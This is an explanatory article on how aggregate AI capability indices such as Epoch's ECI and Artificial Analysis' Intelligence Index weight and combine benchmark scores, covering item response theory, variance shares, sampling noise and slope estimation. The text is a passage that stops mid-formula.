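# How much each benchmark counts in an aggregate AI capability score

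## How many benchmark scores become one capability score

An aggregate AI capability score is a single number that summarises how well an AI model performs across many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks (its items) with a fixed rule for marking the answers, so anyone can run two AI models on it and compare their scores, which are usually percentages. For example, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of faults in real software that the AI model has to repair, and FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems grouped into tiers, of which Tier 4 is the hardest.

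A single benchmark does not stay useful for long. Researchers call it saturated once the AI models of interest score near its maximum, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, says usually takes one to three years. FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated faster. In early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* later reported 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By late November 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a results page for a model OpenAI released in December 2025, listed a best score of 100%.

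The same problem occurs at the bottom of the range. A bad AI model and a terrible one both score 0% on a hard benchmark, as Epoch AI points out in its plain-language account of the problem. A benchmark can only compare AI models that score in the middle of its range, and they do not stay there for long. Comparing an AI model from 2023 with one from 2026, or checking whether progress is speeding up, therefore requires more than one benchmark and a way to combine them. People also clearly want to see AI models ranked. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) announced the release of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by its rank on Artificial Analysis' own composite index, second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

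### Averaging the scores

The obvious way to combine benchmark scores into one number is a weighted average. The designers of the index choose a multiplier for each benchmark, called its nominal weight. They multiply each score by its weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights. Anyone can check the calculation, and if every AI model has a score on every benchmark, the average works as well as the choice of benchmarks and weights allows.

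The table below covers six of the benchmarks on Epoch's GPT-5.2 page and three AI models released within a month of each other in late 2025.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess Puzzles | 48% | no result | 14% |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | 23% | no result | 22% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 32% | no result | 5% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 37% | no result | 46% |
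| GPQA Diamond | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 77% |
| Plain average of the available results | 51% | 83% | 42% |

On the plain average, Gemini 3 Pro leads by more than thirty points because it has no scores on the four benchmarks where the other two models did badly. Averaging only the two benchmarks that all three models share gives 82.5%, 83% and 81.5%, nearly a tie, but discards most of the evidence. Another option is to fill the gaps with a guess at what Gemini 3 Pro would have scored. A sensible guess requires some idea of how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is, on a common scale. The second way of building an index starts by estimating both.

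### Inferring a latent ability

A latent ability is a quantity that can be inferred from scores on many tests but not observed directly. Education researchers have long used item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates test-takers' abilities and the properties of test items together, to compare students who sat different exams. Similarly, chess players and chess puzzles have Elo ratings on the same scale, and the gap between a player's rating and a puzzle's rating predicts whether the player will solve it.

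The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an index of this kind. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind paid for the paper, though Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index describes the ECI itself as an independent product over which Epoch has full rights. One equation does most of the work:

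expected score of AI model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

*C_m* is the AI model's capability, the number that the index reports. Each model has one capability value, which is the same whether the benchmark tests chess or software repair. *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units as capability. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the bracket is zero, σ(0) is one half, and the expected score is 50%. The slope, *α_b*, sets how sharply the expected score rises with capability near that point.

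The expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as an AI model's capability rises. It stays near the minimum while the model is far too weak for the benchmark, climbs through the middle, and levels off near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. An AI model with a capability score of 140 should get 25% on it, one at 145 should get 48%, and one at 150 should get 72%, so five points of capability in this range add 23 or 24 percentage points. By the same equation, going from 160 to 165 raises the expected score only from about 96% to about 98%.

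Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because they reasoned that the simplest assumption is a straight line, with the score growing in proportion to capability, except that no score can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Rounding off the corners where the line meets those limits produces an S. They also note that benchmark scores tend to follow such a curve as developers use more computing power and as time passes.

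Epoch first rescales benchmark scores to run from 0% to 100%, because guessing can earn points and errors in the answer key can put a perfect score out of reach. On a multiple-choice test with four options, pure guessing earns 25%, so Epoch counts 25% as zero, and a raw 40% becomes 20%. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% across Tiers 1–3, so the highest score an AI model could properly earn was 57%. Epoch rescales that maximum to 100%, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

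### Fitting all the unknowns at once

The equation gives a score from capability, difficulty and slope, but in practice only the scores are known. Working out the other three from the scores is, in a way, circular. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AI models rate as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks rate as more difficult if capable AI models do badly on them.

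An invented example shows why the circle is harmless. Suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both with a slope of 1, and three AI models. The first model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and has no result on the hard one. The second scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. The third scores 88% on the hard benchmark and has no result on the easy one. If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0, the first model's capability is also 0, because it scored 50% there. The second model's capability is 2, because it scored 88% there and σ(2) is about 0.88. It scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. The third model scored 88% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 2 above that difficulty, or 4. The first and third models have no benchmark in common, but we can still calculate that their capabilities differ by 4 and predict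 that the third would score about 98% on the easy benchmark.

With real data, no set of values reproduces every score exactly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have given 6,802 scores, so about four in five were missing. They estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, 255 values in all. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used a standard least-squares routine to adjust all the values together, minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores plus a mild penalty on extreme estimates. The fit takes a few seconds.

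In November 2026, Epoch kept the equation but replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which yields a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best one (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The published ECI is now the mean of that range, with a 90% interval around it. The new version also allows some benchmarks to have noisier results than others. The ranges can be used to estimate how likely one AI model is to be more capable than another. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability for Claude Fable 5.1 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The update moved scores by only about one point on average for AI models stronger than GPT-4.

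Benchmark scores alone don't determine the zero of the capability scale or the size of its unit. In the invented case, adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each prediction unchanged, because the equation uses only the difference between them. Multiplying all the capabilities and difficulties by ten and dividing the slopes by ten also leaves the predictions unchanged. Infinitely many scales fit the data equally well, so researchers have to choose one. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch instead sets the values of two AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This fixes the scale for every other value, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale.

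An ECI of 150 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI treats a ten-point gap as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, at least in theory, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI finds that the best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" AI models (those that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Because the two anchors' scores are fixed, they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

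### The index as it stands

The ECI began with nearly 40 benchmarks and had 59 by September 2026. Epoch runs 13 of them itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. The other 14 are mostly older tests, such as MMLU and WinoGrande, for which it relies on developer-reported scores. Epoch was reporting scores for 264 AI models in September, but its site ranked 242 in late November. The drop may reflect a stricter entry rule. An AI model once needed four benchmark scores of any size, and under the Bayesian method it needs at least four between 10% and 90%.

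Bogaart and colleagues reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on its release in November 2026, against a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, as the two AI models that now lead the index. A couple of weeks after the record, the highest score on Epoch's site was 173. Small changes like this are normal because one fit covers the whole table, so a new result anywhere in it can shift the score of an AI model whose own results have not changed.

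Ho and colleagues concede that capability is "of course" not really a single quantity, but say they used a single number, the simplest version, to see whether it would be informative. It predicts benchmark scores rather well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predicted scores account for an average of 81% of the variation in the actual ones, and on those with more than 25 results, for 71%. They also compared their capability estimates with time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a task (in human working time) an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When they made the same comparison using scores from each of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. FrontierMath by itself reached 97%, but that figure is based on only about ten AI models,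 and a high figure is easier to get with so few.

The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better there. Ho and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign that developers specialise. If they do, an AI model's score depends on which benchmarks the index includes, and Epoch's own breakdowns support this. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 at the time, but 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on the software ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 overall and 167 on software, so it ranked below GPT-6 Astra overall but above it on software.

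How much each benchmark counts therefore matters a good deal, but the equation contains no weights. It has a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, both estimated from the data. Nobody at Epoch decides that FrontierMath should count for twice as much as chess. The benchmarks also can't all count equally. On the ARC-AGI figures above, an AI model at 169, the old record, should score about 99.3% on that benchmark, and one at 174, the new record, about 99.8%. That is a difference of half a percentage point, so the evidence for the gap between the two records has to come mainly from other benchmarks in the table.

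Epoch's page on the index describes the ECI as "giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal", whereas the launch post referred to "difficulty-based task weighting". These claims differ because a benchmark on which every AI model scores zero is as difficult as possible but carries almost no signal about which model is best.

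## What it means for a benchmark to be important

Carrying a lot of signal is only one way for a benchmark to be important to an index. There are at least five:

- Nominal weight: the designers' multiplier in a weighted average.
- Correlation with the total: how closely AI models' scores on the benchmark line up with their scores on the whole index.
- Information: how much a score on the benchmark narrows the uncertainty about an AI model's capability.
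- Influence of a changed score: how far an AI model's total moves when its result on the benchmark goes up or down by a given amount.
- Effect of removal: how much the totals, and the order of the AI models, change when someone recomputes the index without the benchmark.

These can differ completely. The table below describes three invented benchmarks, each in an index that is a plain average, so every benchmark has the same nominal weight.

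| Benchmark | Nominal weight | Correlation with total | Information | Influence of a changed score | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated: every AI model scores 97% | equal | none | almost none | equal | order unchanged |
| Random: scores are pure luck, from 0% to 100% | equal | high | none | equal | order reshuffled |
| Interchangeable: same scores as every other benchmark in the index | equal | perfect | high | equal | nothing changes |

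Mistyping one AI model's 97% on the saturated benchmark as 87% would lower that model's average as much as a ten-point error on any other benchmark. But the saturated benchmark does not separate the AI models, and removing it only widens all the gaps in the average by the same factor. The random benchmark correlates highly with the total if AI models differ by just a few points on everything else, because the average then mostly follows the random scores. The interchangeable benchmark is a good test and would be very informative on its own, but it adds no information when several others give the same scores.

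In a plain average, a one-point change in a benchmark's score moves the total by that benchmark's nominal weight, so those two columns match. They differ if the designers rescale the scores first. Suppose the designers divide each benchmark's scores by their spread, which is 1 point on one benchmark and 15 points on another. If the two benchmarks have equal nominal weights, a one-point change in the raw score on the first moves the total 15 times as much as the same change on the second.

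### What the weights in an average do

Since a weighted average is so simple, we can calculate exactly how much of the variation in the total comes from each benchmark. Variation here means the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. For a benchmark *b*,

share of the variance = w_b × s_b × r_b / s_T

where *w_b* is the nominal weight (with all the weights adding up to 1), *s_b* is the spread of the benchmark's scores across AI models, *r_b* is the correlation between those scores and the total, and *s_T* is the spread of the total. The shares add up to 100%. Designers choose only the weight. The spread and the correlation depend on the benchmark and on which AI models are in the table.

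Suppose an index gives equal weight to three uncorrelated benchmarks whose scores have standard deviations of 1, 5 and 15 points. Their variances are 1, 25 and 225, which add up to 251. Despite their equal weights, the benchmarks account for about 0.4%, 10% and 90% of the variance in the total. For each to account for a third, the weights would need to be about 79%, 16% and 5%.

Real benchmarks are correlated, because an AI model that does well on one usually does well on the others. If every pair in the example has a correlation of 0.8, the variance shares become 4%, 22% and 74%. The narrow benchmark's share has grown tenfold, although its own scores are no more spread out. Its correlation with the total has risen from 0.06 to 0.85. The square of that correlation is 72%, compared with 97% for the wide benchmark, so the two look fairly similar by this measure even though the wide benchmark's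 variance share is eighteen times as large.

Designers usually correct for unequal spreads by standardising. They subtract each benchmark's average score and divide by its spread, so that every benchmark has a spread of 1. In the uncorrelated example, each benchmark then contributes exactly a third of the variance. Standardising also lets designers combine results in different units, such as percentages and Elo ratings.

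Standardising can also do harm, because a small spread is sometimes small for a good reason. Suppose the narrow benchmark has 1,000 questions and AI models score about 95% on it. The chance selection of questions gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points, so nearly half of the variance on that benchmark could be noise. Standardising magnifies this noise along with any real differences. The spread also depends on which AI models are in the table. If the designers add a dozen weak ones, the spreads grow, and the standardised gap between two strong models shrinks even though their raw scores haven't changed.

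Standardising scores also leaves the correlations between them unchanged. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who scores faculty members on publications, teaching and administration, standardises all three scores and weights them equally. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publishing.

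### Evidence from country and university rankings

Statisticians worked on this problem long before anyone ranked AI models, because governments and newspapers like to rank countries and universities by weighted averages, which the literature calls composite indicators. Paruolo and colleagues measure the importance of a component by how much of the variance in the total would disappear, on average, if that component were held fixed:

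S_b = Var(E[T | x_b]) / Var(T)

Here *T* is the total and *x_b* is the score on component *b*. For a benchmark, we would group the AI models by their score on it and average the totals within each group. *S_b* is the variance of those averages divided by the variance of the totals. If *S_b* is 0.8, fixing the benchmark score would remove 80% of the variance in the totals.

If the relationship between the benchmark and the total is linear, *S_b* equals the squared correlation. *S_b* also works when the relationship is curved, which is useful because benchmark scores flatten out near 0% and 100%. The calculation needs only the scores and the totals, so it could work as easily for the ECI as for an average. But when benchmarks are correlated, their *S_b* values can add up to more than 1, because several benchmarks can each predict the same variation in the total.

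Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six indices. In the Sustainable Society Index, two components each had a weight of 2/7, but fixing one would have removed 67% of the variance and fixing the other only 9%. This happened because countries that did well on some components tended to do badly on others. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 1/9 and life expectancy a weight of 1/3, yet their importance was almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.80. All four components of that index were strongly correlated, and Paruolo and colleagues write that in such cases "the weights are little more than cosmetic".

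Designers often can't fix this by choosing better weights. For five of the indices, Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would have produced the importance the designers seemed to want. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution without negative weights. No designer could defend a negative weight, because a country would lose points for doing better. Even the Sustainable Society Index needed weights of 0.16 and 0.41 for the two components that were supposed to be equally important.

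In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) split the measure into what a component contributes through its correlation with the others and what it contributes by itself. They predict the component from all the others, treat the prediction error as the component's own part, and calculate how much of the variance in the total that part explains. In the example with correlations of 0.8, the narrow benchmark's 72% falls to less than 0.1%, so nearly all of its apparent importance came from its correlation with the other two. The wide benchmark's 97% falls to 16%.

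Becker and colleagues use three case studies to show when adjusting weights can give components their intended importance. To compare importance with weights, they rescale the values of *S_b* to add up to 1. The seven components of the Good Country Index each had a weight of 0.143, but their importance ranged from 0.017 to 0.235. The Water Retention Index also had equal weights, and the importance of its components ranged from 0.096 to 0.313. These components were only weakly correlated, however, and adjusting the weights made them equally important. In the Resource Governance Index, one component had a weight of 0.4 and the other three had weights of 0.2. The heavier component's importance was 0.303, only slightly more than the 0.276 of the next most important component. Achieving the intended importance would have required weights of 1.30 and −0.46 for those two.

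When negative weights were ruled out, the closest solution for the Resource Governance Index put almost all the weight on one component and none on the other three. Becker and colleagues take this to mean that the index could drop those three, because the remaining component already contained most of their information. Even so, the new weights moved South Africa down 31 places out of 58. AI benchmarks are strongly correlated, so they are probably closer to this case than to the water index. Reweighting them may barely change the broad order of models but still move a model with uneven scores a long way.

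None of these calculations measures how good a component is. For example, the random benchmark in the first table would get an excellent value of *S_b*.

### The weights in the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, current since November 2026. They fall into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25%. One evaluation, AA-Omniscience, supplies two components. The last column below is the weight divided by the number of questions, calculated from the published figures.

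| Component | Weight | Questions or tasks | Most that one question can add, in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | 91 | not applicable (Elo rating) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 15% | 132 | 0.11 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 15% | 70 | 0.21 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | 66 | 0.15 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics problems) | 10% | 40 | 0.25 |
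| HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy (factual questions) | 10% | 3,000 | 0.003 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% | 3,000 | varies |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 657 | 0.008 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 | 0.05 |

CritPt and AA-Omniscience accuracy have the same nominal weight, but one CritPt physics problem can change the total score 75 times as much as one AA-Omniscience factual question.

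Designers choose weights based on what they want to measure and what they worry about. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% in version 4.2, released in September, to make the index harder to game. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives AA-Briefcase 30% of the weight in an index for finance and accounting, twice its weight in the general index.

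Calculating the variance shares would require the spread of every component across AI models, but two design choices show how easily a component's spread can change while its nominal weight stays the same. Artificial Analysis counts only 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt v2, having dropped the 30 that seven leading AI models solved in all five attempts. If two AI models both solve all 30 dropped problems, a gap of 4 points between them on the full set becomes 7 points on the remaining 40. At a weight of 10%, that gap adds 0.7 index points instead of 0.4. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the Elo rating and divides by 2,000, so a lead of 200 Elo points adds 1.5 index points. Dividing by 1,000 instead would raise that to 3 without changing the published weight of 15%.

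Benchmarks with equal weights can also differ in how much removing them changes an AI model's total. Removing a benchmark with weight *w* from an average changes the model's total, T, by w(T − x)/(1 − w), where *x* is its score on that benchmark. When weights are equal, the size of the change depends on how far the score is from the total. Raschka's (2026) online gallery of AI model designs lists Mistral Large 4 with 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category, for a total of 26.0. Removing knowledge work would lower the total to about 21, and removing science would raise it to about 30. Raschka calculates the category scores separately and warns that their average can differ from the official total, though here the two agree to within a tenth of a point.

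Swapping benchmarks can change which model leads. Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra in version 4.2 of Artificial Analysis's aggregate score. Later that month, Artificial Analysis replaced two components with a combined weight of 15%, and the two models tied at 53. GPT-6 Astra led by 7.1 points on one of the new components, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10%, so that lead gave it a 0.7-point advantage in the total score. The same update also improved the handling of images in GDP.pdf, so the swap may not explain the whole change.

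### Signal and sampling noise

Some of the variation in any benchmark's scores is due to luck. With a different set of questions, equally hard on average, every AI model would have got a slightly different score. This sampling noise is larger when a benchmark has fewer questions. In an equally weighted average of *G* benchmarks, a benchmark with *n* questions adds v/(G²n) to the noise variance of the average, where *v* is the variance of the results on a single question. If *v* is the same, a benchmark with a tenth as many questions adds ten times as much noise variance.

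Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, tested five variants of a small AI model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on two benchmarks and averaged the scores. GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems, and MMLU has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. GSM8K made up 8.6% of the questions but contributed about 91% of the noise in the average. This is almost entirely due to the difference in size, because GSM8K's share would also be 91% if single questions on both benchmarks had the same variance.

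Yang and Chen studied one way of gaming a leaderboard, in which a developer privately tests many variants of an AI model and submits only the best, whose score is then partly due to luck. They mention that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one platform before a release. The developer gains more when the variants' scores vary more independently, since identical variants would offer no choice. When all the questions were pooled, the typical correlation between two variants was about 0.9, so they looked nearly identical. The correlation between their averages was only 0.46, because most of the noise came from GSM8K, the smaller benchmark, where the variants differed more. A developer who chose the variant with the best average would largely be choosing the one that had been lucky on GSM8K.

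The result depends on treating every question as a separate draw. When Yang and Chen instead resampled MMLU by whole subjects, assuming that questions within a subject go right or wrong together, the correlation between averages rose to 0.92, which suggests that MMLU was then contributing most of the noise. Whether a benchmark is small therefore depends on how many independent pieces of evidence it contains, which may be far fewer than its number of questions. Yang and Chen also checked 394 gaps between adjacent AI models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by average benchmark score. Treating questions as separate draws, they found that 391 of the gaps were too small to rule out luck, even before considering hidden variants.

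The variance shares calculated earlier include noise. Suppose the benchmark with a spread of 5 points has 100 questions, and each AI model has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right. Luck alone would produce a spread of 5 points, so the benchmark's entire 10% share could be noise. On a 100-question benchmark with a spread of 15 points, luck would account for only about a ninth of the variance.

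The Artificial Analysis index gives large weights to several small benchmarks. If single questions are equally variable, CritPt's 40 problems add 75 times as much noise variance as the 3,000 questions behind AA-Omniscience accuracy. On the same assumption, about 95% of the index's sampling noise comes from CritPt, FrontierCode and the two Terminal-Bench tests, which together have 308 tasks and half the nominal weight. This estimate leaves out AA-Briefcase because its Elo rating does not fit the formula. If the questions are independent, this sampling noise produces a standard error of at most about 1.5 index points. The standard error is smaller for a gap between two AI models, because both answer the same questions and some of the noise cancels. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 308 tasks three or five times, which reduces the noise from individual attempts but not from the choice of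 tasks.

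## Discrimination and the slope of a benchmark

The ECI has a slope for each benchmark but no nominal weights, and the slope is easy to mistake for a weight. Test designers call the slope "discrimination" and usually define it for a single item.

### From one question to a whole benchmark

In the two-parameter version of item response theory, the probability that an AI model answers an item correctly is

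P(correct) = σ(a(C − b))

where *C* is the AI model's capability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. This has the same form as the ECI equation, but it predicts one right or wrong answer instead of a percentage on a whole benchmark. Near the item's difficulty, each extra point of capability adds about *a*/4 to the probability. With a discrimination of 0.3 per ECI point, that is 7.5 percentage points, and the probability rises from 20% to 80% over about nine points of capability. If the discrimination were infinite, the curve would be a step, with every AI model below the difficulty failing and every one above it passing.

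A benchmark score is an average over items, so the benchmark's curve is the average of the items' curves. If those curves rise in different places, their average is flatter than any of them. Suppose a benchmark has three items, each with a discrimination of 0.3. If all three have a difficulty of 145, an AI model at 145 should score 50% and one at 150 should score 82%. If the difficulties are instead 125, 145 and 165, with the same discriminations, the model at 145 should still score 50%, but the one at 150 should score only 61%, because five points of capability make almost no difference on the easy item or the hard one.

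If the difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, there is a simple approximation:

benchmark slope ≈ a / √(1 + a²s²/2.9)

The formula works because the logistic curve of a single item is very close to a cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.7/*a*. Averaging over normally distributed difficulties adds their variance, *s*², to the item's own variance of 2.9/*a*² (2.9 is roughly 1.7 squared). Converting the total back into a logistic slope gives the formula. If every item has a discrimination of 0.3 per ECI point, the benchmark slope is about 0.22 when the spread of difficulties, *s*, is 5 points and about 0.08 when it is 20.

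### ARC-AGI and WeirdML

Two real benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have slopes close to these. WeirdML asks AI models to write machine-learning code for unusual tasks. Epoch AI gives both benchmarks a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
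| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Ho and colleagues describe the slope in plain terms as how quickly a benchmark saturates. The best AI models have recently gained 14 points a year on the aggregate capability score. At that pace, their scores would rise from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

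In their paper, Ho and colleagues instead say that the slope "controls the spread in difficulty" of a benchmark's tasks, but the slope also depends on how sharp the tasks are. WeirdML's slope of 0.08 would fit perfectly sharp tasks with a difficulty spread of about 21 points. It would also fit equally difficult tasks with a discrimination of 0.08 each, or anything in between. The slope does limit the spread, which can't exceed 1.7 divided by the slope even if the tasks are perfectly sharp. For ARC-AGI, the limit is about 8 points. One of the people who wrote *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, considered describing benchmarks by an equivalent set of right-or-wrong items, but suspected that more than one set would fit.

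Results on individual questions would settle this, but Ho and colleagues fitted whole-benchmark scores because question-level results aren't available for many benchmarks. The scoring rule may also affect the slope. Ho and colleagues list WeirdML's score as a mean accuracy and ARC-AGI's as the percentage correct, so a model can get partial credit on a WeirdML task. This probably makes WeirdML's curve flatter.

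### What a low slope can mean

A low slope can also mean a benchmark's scores depend little on general capability. Factor analysis, a related method for finding common causes behind correlated scores, measures this dependence with a loading. An item's loading is the correlation between the common ability and the AI model's underlying performance on that item. The model answers correctly when this underlying performance passes some threshold. A loading of 1 means the common ability alone determines the answer, and a loading of 0 means it has no effect.

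For a single item, discrimination and loading are two ways of writing the same thing. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, convert one to the other with

loading = a / √(1 + a²)

where *a* is the discrimination per standard deviation of ability. Strictly, this formula is for normal curves, and a logistic discrimination should first be divided by 1.7. The median discrimination in their study was 1.49, which gives a loading of 0.83 without the division and 0.66 with it. Either way, a steeper item has a higher loading.

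This doesn't apply to whole benchmarks. A benchmark with a thousand questions of very different difficulties has a low slope, but its scores could still track capability almost perfectly, because the luck in individual answers averages out.

Suppose instead that all the questions are equally difficult, with a discrimination of 0.3, but success also depends on a special skill such as reading images. If this skill varies among equally capable AI models with a standard deviation of 20 ECI points, the spread in skill replaces the spread in difficulty in the slope formula, and the slope is again 0.08. An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should then score nearly 100% if it is a standard deviation above average in the special skill, and nearly 0% if it is a standard deviation below. If the low slope came from a spread in difficulty, both models would score about 50%.

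The two explanations therefore predict very different amounts of scatter around the same curve. The ECI estimates this scatter separately, as the benchmark's noise. GeoBench, the image benchmark that favoured Gemini models, seems to depend partly on a special skill.

### How well researchers can estimate discrimination

Discrimination varies a lot from item to item. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports results for up to 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks, which check things like whether a model refuses harmful requests. Within every benchmark, the items' estimated discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten. Ability here means a tendency to give the answers that each benchmark rewards, but the statistics are the same as for capability.

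Some of that variation is real. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared their statistical model with a simpler one that gives every item the same discrimination, and a standard significance test rejected the simpler one on all eight benchmarks. But the simpler one scored better on seven of the eight under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a statistical model for each extra quantity it has to estimate. They attribute this to the size of the penalty, since separate discriminations add between 200 and 1,300 quantities to estimate from only about 170 AI models. Both results make sense if the items do differ in discrimination but there are too few AI models to estimate by how much.

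Their refitting test supports the same conclusion. They split the AI models into two random halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated those items' discrimination in the other. On average, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two of the benchmarks on harmful requests. Some drop is inevitable, because the highest estimates are usually high partly by chance, but this one is very large.

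Some items have no finite best estimate of discrimination. If every strong AI model passes an item and every weak one fails it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate keeps growing until the software stops. This is more likely with fewer models. Sharma and colleagues used 29 models' answers to 428 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Between 14% and 26% of the questions had an estimated discrimination above 5, depending on the random starting values, and the team capped these at 5. The median was 2.63 for computer science questions and 0.77 for engineering questions. The exact medians changed with the starting values, but computer science always had the highest and engineering the lowest.

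Discrimination may also depend on wording. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 small AI models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They ranked the problems by difficulty and by discrimination in each language. The average correlation between two languages' rankings was 0.48 for difficulty but only 0.10 for discrimination.

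Estimation error can't explain all of this. Dhar and colleagues split the AI models into two random halves, and within a single language the discriminations from the two halves had a correlation of 0.61. The estimates were fairly repeatable within one language but hardly transferred to another. A problem that sharply separates strong and weak AI models in English may not do so in Japanese, even though the mathematics is identical.

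None of these studies tests the ECI's own slopes, which describe whole benchmarks. A benchmark score averages many answers, so it provides much more evidence than one right or wrong answer. But the original ECI dataset had only about 35 scores per benchmark, and many of those were probably too close to 0% or 100% to help much in estimating the slope.

### How priors pull slopes together

Researchers deal with unstable slopes by adding a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one that makes extremely high discriminations unlikely. When they repeated the refitting test with priors, the top 25 items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

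The Bayesian version of the ECI also has a prior on slopes. Epoch AI assumes that the logarithms of the slopes follow a bell curve and estimates its width from all the benchmarks together. The prior for the width is centred on 0.5. At that value, about two-thirds of benchmarks would have slopes between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical one.

The prior has a bigger effect on a benchmark with less evidence. Suppose the width is 0.5 and there are two benchmarks whose own scores suggest a slope three times the typical one. The first has many mid-range scores, so the standard error of its log slope is only 0.1. The second has few, and its standard error is 1. If the errors are roughly normal, the estimate on the log scale keeps a share of its distance from the typical slope equal to

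width² / (width² + standard error²)

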